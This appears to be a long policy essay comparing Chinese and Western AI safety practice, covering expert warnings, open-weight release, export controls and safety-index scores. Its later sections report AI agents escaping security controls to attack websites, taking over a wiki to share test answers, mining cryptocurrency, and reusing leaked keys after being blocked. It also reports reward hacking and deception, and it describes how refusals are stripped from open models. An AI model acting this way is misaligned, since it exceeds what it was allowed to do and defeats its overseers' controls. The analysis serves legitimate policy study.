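A direct comparison with American safety research is harder to find. A commenter on the Logogram essay searched a public map of the scientific literature and found only eight clusters of safety research in which Chinese institutions had more than a tenth of the papers. Three of the six clusters the commenter listed concerned robustness, which is a model's resistance to attack and manipulation. That fits Concordia's finding that Chinese robustness work was strong. But the commenter didn't give the total number of clusters or the American share of each, so the search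 is better evidence of where Chinese researchers concentrate than of how far behind they are.

### What the scientists think

Chinese experts do discuss AI's risks, although the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told Congress in 2025 that he suspected "no parallel conversation" was going on in China. Their discussion is harder to interpret, because they rarely contradict the party in public.

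Logogram sensibly argues that Chinese experts have a good deal of freedom while top leaders have not settled on a position, so what the experts choose to emphasise probably reflects what they think. Some may talk about existential risk to look farsighted. But they are unlikely to be trying to deceive Americans, because most of the speeches that Logogram cites were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and were not promoted abroad.

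The bluntest warnings come from Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He said at WAIC in 2024 that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi has warned the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin also signed it. He is a former president of the internet company Baidu, now works at Tsinghua and was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

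Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory worries mainly about the balance between safety and capability. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The law is hard to use as a rule because the angle depends on the units, and there is no common unit for safety and capability. A developer whose safety work already lags could also follow the law and keep the same gap forever. Zhou has put resources behind the idea, though, and his laboratory has one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China. He wants developers to "make safe AI" rather than make AI safe afterwards, but Logogram found that his flagship example, a model called SafeWork-R1, was trained in much the usual way.

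Huang Tiejun, who chairs BAAI, has written about machines that surpass the human brain since 2015. He hoped then that they would be less narrow-minded than people, but said he didn't know whether to expect angels or devils. In 2023 he signed an American open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 he preferred to speed up defences, arguing that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt the spear. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted it would happen. BAAI itself has not matched the two, and Logogram points out that it is not a major producer of safety research.

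Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, thinks intelligence and control are inherently in tension, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to be intelligent. He said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control only once machines rivalled them, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about the unpredictability of neural networks, and he worried most about fraud using faked video and audio. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress the problem.

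Logogram finds these three men broadly reasonable but sometimes vague, as though few people had argued with them. Huang's 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, for instance, proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then calls this extremely difficult one paragraph later.

The best-known person on the other side is Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, quotes him telling a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026 that "development is paramount." Gao opposed restrictions that hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted rules that make systems trustworthy.

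Gao is sceptical about slowing down, but he does not necessarily think catastrophe is impossible. He was one of Huang's co-authors on the 2021 paper. CAICT similarly ranked loss of control fairly low because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Prominent Chinese experts seem to disagree less about whether the danger exists than about how soon it will arrive and how much growth is worth giving up to address it.

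### Joint statements, and the call to slow down

Yao also co-convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists agree on public statements. At the October 2023 meeting near Oxford, they said that uncontrolled AI development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity" and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

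At the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber attacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do these things. These red lines are far more specific than the safety commitments that Chinese companies signed that December. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies together. Xue Lan signed two of the three statements. The statements bind only the people who signed them, and none has a way to make a developer comply.

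Slowing AI development is more divisive. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help slow the industry. They wanted ways to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once, with international coordination in building them (Fortune, 2026). Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) found no sign that Beijing was interested.

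The angrier Chinese reaction came in September, to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) collected responses from engineers. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that a pause is manageable for people who already have resources but not for those still building their careers. Ronny He of MiniMax asked why the Americans always got to define the game and then change its rules. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reported that China Daily, the state-owned newspaper, compared the slowdown proposal to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

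The objections to Amodei's proposals are mostly about who would gain from a slowdown, and they don't show that the critics take the danger lightly. Amodei had asked Washington to tighten its limits on chips for China, and predicted that his measures would widen the American lead over the next three to five years. A Chinese engineer could object to that and still agree with everything he wrote about risk. On the day China Daily published its editorial, the standards committee TC260 warned that AI was beginning to improve itself, which was one of Amodei's own reasons for caution. The objections are also a poor guide to what Chinese engineers thought of the July letter, because its signatories wanted the same rules for everyone.

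### From the scientists to the official texts

The clearest case of influence concerns the phrase "human control".

- In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable.
- In 2021 an advisory committee to the science ministry, with Xue Lan in the chair, published ethical norms that called for AI to be always under human control.
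- In November 2023 a vice minister of science stressed human control at the first international AI safety summit, in Britain, and the foreign minister did so at home a few months later.
- In July 2026 President Xi used the same phrase in his speech at WAIC, in the translation by Tsinghua CISS, the security institute that Fu leads.

The 2021 step is good evidence of influence, because a committee of experts wrote the sentence and it became part of an official text. But the ministry had chosen the committee, so officials had asked for this advice. The later steps show only that the wording matches. Keeping machines under human control is a common idea, and a ruling party that places a high value on control could have reached it on its own. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me", which suggests that the two agree but doesn't show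 that the researcher had a hand in the remarks.

Early warning may be a more distinctive idea, and so easier to trace. At its launch in February 2025, CnAISDA proposed warnings about AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. That April, the Politburo called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and Xi repeated the phrase in 2026. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA may be influencing China's leaders. The timing is consistent with this, but governments use much the same language when planning for floods and epidemics, so the wording may have come from elsewhere.

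What didn't cross over is also interesting. In English, CnAISDA asked for early warning "thresholds", which would give a developer a definite point at which to act. The Chinese version of the same sentence asks only for early warnings. Both versions mention red lines, but only as something on which scientists should reach a consensus. (The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had spoken of red lines in January 2024, two months before the scientists met in Beijing, so that idea can't have reached him from their statement.)

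The scientists' best opportunity for influence now is probably in technical standards. Zhou chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, his deputies come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates information security. These organisations can turn a researcher's proposal into a requirement for companies. In April 2026 the committee's priorities included agent safety, guardrails and a method for assessing the maturity of an organisation's AI security. That method resembles the grading work at Tsinghua, though it may have other origins.

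Influence on the companies is harder to find. Yao's undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, the Yao Class, has trained many of the people who went on to China's leading AI start-ups, and they almost certainly know his views. Yet two years after Yao's warning at WAIC, Graylin found little concern about loss of control at the laboratories.

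## Do competition, chip shortages and open release lead to more risk?

A Chinese lab could ignore the scientists' warnings without having an unusual appetite for risk. It may be short of money and chips, and worried that a rival will release first if it waits. Any company in that position would face the same pressures, whatever its country's attitude to risk.

### Too many models and too little revenue

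Chinese developers have been undercutting one another since May 2024, when DeepSeek offered its V2 model for one yuan per million input tokens (words or parts of words). Within weeks, Alibaba had cut the price of one Qwen model by 97 percent, and Baidu had made two of its models free.

Chinese labs' domestic revenue is still weak. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese customers pay for video generation but spend little on text models and general assistants, so labs increasingly depend on foreign customers. Many competitors have already given up. The WAIC exhibition featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later.

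Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses show that in 2024 each spent between six and seven times its revenue on research and development. Companies like these need new investors, and a successful release is the easiest way to attract them.

The effect on safety is easiest to see in a decision about whether to delay a release. Delay pays for the company only if

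chance that the delay prevents an accident × the accident's cost to the company > weeks of delay × cost of each week

Competition makes each week of delay more expensive for a company. A company also can't lose more than it is worth in an accident. If a start-up worth $5 billion caused $500 billion of damage, it would bear at most 1 percent of the harm. It would therefore delay too little even if its managers calculated perfectly and disliked risk as much as anyone.

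A stock listing could make a lab take more risk or less. Shareholders want growth, but a listed company has to disclose serious risks, and its share price could fall if something goes wrong. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 over safety seven months after listing, so having public shareholders evidently doesn't rule out a short delay.

The companies also want to catch up. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5 percent of America's computing power and is two years behind as a result. They also report that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. A company that is behind is tempted to skip precautions, but it also has several months to learn from what goes wrong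 with the leaders' models, provided someone at the company has the job of doing so.

### Do chip controls leave less for safety?

At WAIC 2026, several Chinese developers told Alvin Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more computing power. They argued that a lab short of resources is more likely to cut corners on testing.

Chinese companies don't publish how much computing their safety tests use, but we can make a rough estimate. A model performs about two calculations per active parameter for each token it handles, so a model with 50 billion active parameters, the size we assume here, performs about 10¹¹ calculations per token. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. The test sizes below are fairly generous assumptions.

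| Tests | Tokens | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 written questions, 10,000 tokens each | 1 billion | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 agent tasks, 10 million tokens each | 100 billion | 0.05% |
| Both, repeated on ten versions of the model | about 1 trillion | 0.5% |

Chips work less efficiently when a model writes an answer than when it is being trained. If each calculation took ten times as much chip time as a result, the last row would rise to about 5 percent. A thorough programme of agent tests could therefore use a noticeable amount of computing power, but a lack of chips can't explain why a company doesn't ask its model about pathogens.

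The argument is stronger when applied to staff time. Graylin found that engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to Chinese chips, and some of them could otherwise work on safety. But government rules take up staff time too. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan says that the compulsory tests take up many employee hours, the overwhelming majority of them spent on political and social content. The Chinese government could free some of those hours for work on frontier risks even if companies got no more chips.

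The public record doesn't show that the richest companies do the most testing, as we would expect if scarcity were the main obstacle. Alibaba has far more money than Zhipu, but the Future of Life Institute gave both failing grades for risk assessment. ByteDance may turn out to fit the theory better, since Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the company is expanding its safety testing. This comparison can't settle much, because it covers so few companies and they leave so much undisclosed.

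The people making the argument also want Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, which was the request Graylin heard most often. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against their own designations. Sceptics, as Graylin describes them, think Beijing gives up little by making such overtures, while Washington would have to give up something important. He thinks they are right about the motive but wrong to reject the overtures. He suggests taking a few companies off the lists on a trial basis, with conditions, alongside safety tests that both countries recognise. The argument would be more believable if a company accepted such a bargain and published its results.

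Supplying extra chips without conditions might make little difference to safety. If a laboratory always uses 1 percent of its computing power for safety, doubling its supply doubles the testing but also lets it build a more capable model that needs more testing, so safety improves only if the percentage rises. The United States may already be trying this unconditional approach. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, one American rule permits sales to China of chips 13 times as powerful as those allowed before, up to half the number shipped to American users, though strict enforcement would probably block most sales.

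American supporters of the controls also make a safety argument. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to keep the American lead as large as possible, to give democracies "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". On this view, more caution at the frontier would justify a little less testing in China. But Qian suspects that no lead would ever feel large enough to permit a slowdown. If so, the controls reduce testing in China without adding caution at the frontier.

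### Why nobody can recall a published model

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. Once the company publishes the model's parameters, "it's gone," as the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer says on the Trivium China Podcast. The company can no longer fix every copy or withdraw the model, and it can't see who is running the copies.

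The safeguards are also easy to remove. A model learns most of what it knows early in training, and when the developer later teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, the knowledge remains. A user with the parameters can train the model on examples in which it complies until it stops refusing. Another method needs almost no training. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models, including versions of Qwen, and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models answered harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities.

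*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, concludes that developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks. It proposes degrees of openness, so that a developer could give a risky model to selected researchers before, or instead of, giving it to everyone. Credible evidence is hard to gather before a release because attackers can keep improving their methods for years afterward.

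Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The claim doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model, so it isn't enough to blame open release for the damage.

### What openness gives in return

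Open release also protects people. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Their guardrails couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked its requests, so it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead. CAISI criticised that model's loose guardrails, but in this case they allowed Hugging Face to investigate the attack.

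Outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission, and much of what is known about the safeguards on Chinese models comes from such work. But companies usually keep the training data and training code private, and a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw can't fix the copies already in circulation.

Open release also has commercial appeal. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, told an interviewer that his company's flagship model was closed in 2024, and that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. He said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning paid access to a model on the company's own servers. The strategy has given Chinese developers wide reach. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* estimates that about 70 percent of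 the modified models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese models.

Chip shortages make openness even more attractive. Moonshot couldn't meet the demand for Kimi K3 alone, but once it made the parameters public, other companies could run the model on their own machines. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as turning other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage. Chip controls may therefore add more risk by encouraging open release than by reducing testing budgets. This effect is hard to separate from Zhipu's other reasons for open release, and a company with plenty of chips might still publish its models to win trust.

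Some people inside the companies oppose open release, mostly because it brings in less revenue. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, Moonshot's technicians told a visitor in May 2026 that the company's researchers preferred open release while its marketing team wanted the revenue from a closed model. Chinese media described a similar dispute at Alibaba. The company kept Qwen 3.7 closed and then opened Qwen 3.8, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. Laboratory leaders at WAIC called Alibaba's choices business decisions. If so, a Chinese lab's choice to open or close a model doesn't prove how cautious it is.

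### The Chinese argument about releasing the best models

Chinese experts disagree about whether open release is safe. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the parameters changes little. He said that most people can't afford to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one actor that can, the United States, already has stronger models.

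This is a reasonable answer to worries about hostile states, but it does little to address the threat from criminals, who can rent computing power and need only one successful attack on a hospital. It also gets weaker each year as cheaper chips and smaller models give more people the same abilities.

Huang Li, a Chinese scholar, wants the government to forbid open release of any model whose parameters could help someone synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. In May 2026, at a roundtable convened by China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

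- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file with the regulator.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed.

By late July the state broadcaster was explaining the same logic to the public through a commentary account it runs. Huang's proposal suits frontier risks better because it depends on what a model can do. Chen's third tier could cover a model that is valuable to the state but harmless to everyone else.

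Industry opinion also seems to be changing. In November Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Xi Jinping's promise of openness at WAIC doesn't rule out limits. He used an old slogan, "open source and openness", which AI Under Heaven says refers to sharing technology in general and doesn't guarantee that the best models will stay open.

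### Model export controls

According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), China's commerce ministry discussed foreign access to Chinese models with companies in the summer of 2026, with options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable models inside China. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI.

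Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the additions as proposed, although the draft is sometimes mistaken for a finished rule. So far, companies only have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The table gives the main AI entries as summarised in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a guide by the law firm Akin.

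| Technology | Proposed rule | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban | Security |
| AI that finds software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks | Licence | Security |
| Models trained on China's most sensitive data | Ban | Data security |
| Parameters, source code and design of the leading models | Licence | Mainly protecting technology |
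| Designs for certain AI chips and technology for very large computing clusters | Licence | Protecting technology |

A model counts as leading if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk notes that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October and that only four, including Kimi K3, had reached the parameter threshold.

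Officials cite both safety and keeping core technologies in China as reasons for the export curbs. A ministry spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) said the curbs aim to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) instead stresses the need to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

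The details of the licence for leading models favour the second explanation. Whether a company needs one depends on size and rank, regardless of how much information about weapons the model contains. Safety performance is one of the measures for the top ten, so a company could need a licence because its model was unusually safe, which would be unlikely to happen under a rule written to prevent accidents. None of the AI entries concerns biology, although the draft would separately ban the export of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. The rules also cover only exports, so they don't restrict a harmful model that stays in China.

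ChinaTalk reaches much the same view, reading the entries on frontier models as mainly meant to protect intellectual property and those on hacking as meant to protect state security. The draft may even encourage haste, because technology that is already public falls outside the controls, which gives a company a reason to publish its next model before the rule becomes final.

The ministries promise "automatic licensing" for open-source technology. Colville asks whether this will be little more than paperwork or a real means of control. If officials approve every request without testing the model, the licence adds nothing to safety. Before the draft came out, Schaefer expected a more useful rule, under which companies would offer a new model online at once but wait for a security assessment before publishing its parameters. That would require the kind of delay Zhipu chose for GLM-5.3.

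The proposal seems to have changed what companies do, even as a draft. Ding and Anderson report that in November Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship model without releasing the parameters, while Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before release. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing an ability protects an open model better than training it to refuse, because users can strip out the refusals and use whatever abilities remain. A determined attacker could retrain the model on hacking, but this takes skill and data. The companies may have acted to keep their access to foreign markets, but the releases are still safer.

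An accident would probably make Beijing much more restrictive. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could turn the government against open release, and that its conduct during COVID-19 suggests it would end such releases without sharing what had happened. Closing Chinese models would not affect the copies already abroad, whose users would most need that information.

### The state as a shareholder

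Graylin says that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned but doesn't give the size of the stake. He says that the company has no conventional business model and that its valuation rests partly on expected state support. A lab with such a backer can afford to delay a model. As an owner, the state could also learn about failed tests that DeepSeek would never publish.

But a company that expects to be rescued has less to fear from its mistakes, and a national champion has to keep producing results the nation can celebrate. Ownership also gives officials a reason to be lenient with the company they are supposed to regulate, as it did in coal mining.

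The level of government that owns the shares also matters. Graylin reports that both central and local governments are seeking stakes in AI start-ups, and that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. If a city owns part of a laboratory, its leaders do better on the first three measures whenever the laboratory grows. A central ministry has less to gain from one company's success and more to lose from a national disaster, so it would probably be the more cautious owner.

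In 2021 state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. Most observers saw this as a way to supervise content, and state shareholders in other companies may want the same. A state stake in DeepSeek would probably make the company more obedient, but this would help with frontier risks only if the state asked about them. Graylin adds that start-ups with plans abroad often resist state investment because foreign customers distrust it. If they accepted it, they would lose some of the foreign business that now gives Chinese laboratories a commercial reason to be careful.

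## Are American and European companies more careful?

American and European companies also face pressure to hurry from rivals and impatient investors. The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, is the best available comparison of how carefully developers behave under that pressure. It covers five American-owned companies, the French company Mistral, and three Chinese companies: Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai).

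### Nine companies and no good grades

Seven reviewers, most of them academics, studied evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, which range from testing for dangerous capabilities to protecting whistleblowers. Reviewers gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged these into a score. An A+ is worth 4.3, a C 2.0, and anything below 0.7 is a fail. The standards were absolute, so no company got credit for being small or behind the frontier.

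The winter scores in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition.

| Company | Owner's country | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Zhipu | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
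| Alibaba | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 | No |

The Chinese companies did badly mainly because they have no published safety frameworks and disclose few tests for dangerous capabilities. Zhipu and Alibaba received a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, and all three companies received a little for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Reviewers found little sign that any of them had a strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Zhipu had said in the winter edition that it was developing such a plan, but by summer reviewers criticised it as passive. DeepSeek also did poorly on safety benchmarks, and reviewers criticised Alibaba for retaliating against an employee who reported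 a sexual assault.

The Chinese average fell from 1.04 to 0.74 in half a year, while the American average fell from 1.87 to 1.78. All three Chinese companies got lower grades for risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The lower grades don't necessarily mean the companies became less careful. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added two indicators. The models also became more capable, so a reviewer could reasonably give a lower grade for the same amount of testing.

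### Do national attitudes predict the scores?

If public optimism made laboratories careless, companies from less optimistic countries should score higher in the index. In the 2021 Ipsos survey, Americans and the French were far less positive about AI products than the Chinese. American companies do score higher on average than Chinese ones, but the French company Mistral has the lowest score, even though France was one of the least optimistic countries in the survey.

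The American companies don't fit it well either. They all face the same American public, yet Anthropic and xAI scored 2.01 points apart, almost twice the 1.04-point gap between the American and Chinese averages. Zhipu and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI.

Could the gap between the American and Chinese averages be luck? Suppose nationality made no difference and somebody dealt out the eight American and Chinese scores at random. There are 56 possible hands of three scores, and only three of them have a total as low as the Chinese companies' total. The chance of a hand that bad is

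3 ÷ 56 ≈ 5%

So the gap is probably not just due to chance, but that doesn't show what causes it. American and Chinese companies also differ in money, computing power, legal duties and distance from the frontier. Money can't fully explain the gap, since Meta is far richer than Anthropic and scored half as much.

Nine companies can't establish much about national attitudes. They come from only three countries, so there are really only three data points on attitudes, and almost any theory can find some support in three points. The institute also didn't choose the companies at random. It looked for leading developers, required at least one from each of three continents, and kept DeepSeek although it was outside the top ten when the institute made its selection. It left out ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax. If one of those had scored 2.0, the Chinese average would have risen from 0.74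 to 1.06. And a single French company says very little about French companies in general. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If we count it as European, the European average is 1.17, but that is the average of one fairly good score and one terrible one.)

The scores are more useful as evidence against the strong version of the claim, that a country's attitudes determine how careful its companies are. Anthropic and xAI are both American, so the difference between their scores is enough to refute it.

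### Marks for publishing

The institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just says little about it. It also warns that relying on documents may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure from outside. This seriously limits the index as a way to compare safety cultures.

Every company that answered the institute's survey scored higher than every company that didn't. Meta began answering in 2026 and its score rose, while xAI stopped answering and its score fell. But survey participation doesn't fully explain the changes in score. DeepSeek answered neither time and had the largest fall, and xAI had other problems, including a scandal over sexualised images of children.

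Comparing the areas is a rough check for bias. The averages below are based on letter grades converted into numbers, with an F counted as zero. Because an F covers any score below 0.7, the averages are somewhat too low, especially for the Chinese companies.

| Area | American-owned average | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 |
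| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 |

The gap nearly disappears for current harms, the area that depends least on what companies choose to publish. Reviewers assessed this area using third-party benchmark results and recorded incidents. This suggests that publication habits account for some of the Chinese companies' low scores.

But there are other explanations. Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content, and watermarking is one of the indicators for current harms. American companies also have more lawyers and reporters looking for their mistakes. The current harms grades barely cover weapons or loss of control. In risk assessment, which matters more for those dangers, the gap would exceed a full point even if every Chinese company graded F had the highest score that still counts as an F.

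The institute did try to be fair. It gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies may follow draft rules and official standards where American ones write their own policies, and it included a Chinese expert, Zeng Yi, on the panel. Publishing nothing about safety also counts more against a company as publishing becomes normal. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025.

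Two other rankings show large differences among American companies. One is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only disclosure. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the index's 2025 edition and xAI scored 14, and DeepSeek and Meta were both among the low scorers.

The research company Gray Swan tests models' behaviour instead, so developers don't lose points for disclosing little. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its results for reward hacking. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the seven lowest rates, down to 0.8 percent. Open-weight models from Zhipu, Moonshot and the American chipmaker Nvidia were among the worst. A small Google model had a rate of 62.8 percent, and xAI's Grok had 50.9 percent. Like Concordia's tests, these results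 separate OpenAI and Anthropic from nearly all other developers, including other American companies.

### Promises to pause

Four leading Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all pledged in some form to pause if their models came close to a dangerous threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped those pledges. Anthropic had promised to pause by itself, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements for similar reasons.

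The argument for this change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead. But if every company waits for its rivals to stop, none will, even if all of them would prefer a general pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". A more forgiving view is that the companies would never have paused alone and the new wording is just more honest, which would mean that outsiders gave the old promises too much credit.

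Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- during this period, even though the company had weakened the most important promise in it. Reviewers liked the framework's detailed thresholds and its provision for outside review.

Even after these retreats, the American frameworks contain more than anything the Chinese companies have published. Most Chinese developers never promised to pause.

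Western companies have also held back in ways that cost them money. Ding and Anderson note that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic also refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is a small sacrifice by comparison. (Anthropic's military record is not spotless. Reviewers criticised it over a reported link between its model and an American strike that hit a school in Iran.)

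In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed a call to slow down. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* points out that their companies kept launching products in early October. This isn't very strong evidence of hypocrisy, because one of the launches was a small, cheap model from Anthropic that hardly advances the frontier. A better test will be whether any of these companies delays its most capable model when a rival doesn't.

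### Agents that got out

American companies' agents have entered outside systems besides Hugging Face's. Ding and Anderson report that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents over the summer of 2026 in which their models got past security controls and attacked other organisations' websites.

Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* relays an account from China's Ministry of State Security of how OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' wiki in May and June and used it to share test answers and ways around restrictions. The ministry complained that the companies involved noticed within weeks but didn't promptly warn the public, and that similar activity then appeared on another site. The ministry has an obvious interest in embarrassing an American company, but its complaint about the delay is fair, because the owners of other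 websites could have watched for the agents if they had known.

At least two Chinese disclosures are comparable, though both are milder. The earlier one is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers about training an agent. The company's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from its training servers. The agent had made unauthorised network connections, and the researchers also found that it had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to do either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited Alibaba with handling the problem properly, although the firewall caught it, not the research team.

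The other case involves Tencent. In October 2026 a group of outside researchers called Swarmchasers reported that agents on Tencent's cloud had made 2,818 attempts to get information from Alibaba's map service. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* says the agents were looking for details such as which zoo entrances people use. When the service blocked them, they tried other routes, including access keys they had found in public code. Most attempts failed. Two days after the report, Tencent acknowledged the behaviour and said it came from tests of other developers' models. The newspaper calls this the first such admission by a major Chinese company, but Alibaba's paper had made one ten months earlier.

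Why are there so few Chinese cases? The number that the public hears about is roughly

agent runs × chance that a run goes wrong × chance that the company notices × chance that it tells anyone

Suppose a Chinese company runs a third as many agents as an American one, its agents are half as likely to break out, and it reports half as large a share of the incidents it notices. It would then disclose one incident for every twelve the American company discloses. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how modest differences could combine to produce very few disclosures without an elaborate cover-up.

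Weaker agents are probably part of the reason. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, so a Chinese agent would have had more trouble breaking into a company like Hugging Face. But weakness doesn't explain the shortage of minor incidents. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) describes research in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, got around restrictions and concealed failures. Chatham House cites British research in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal.

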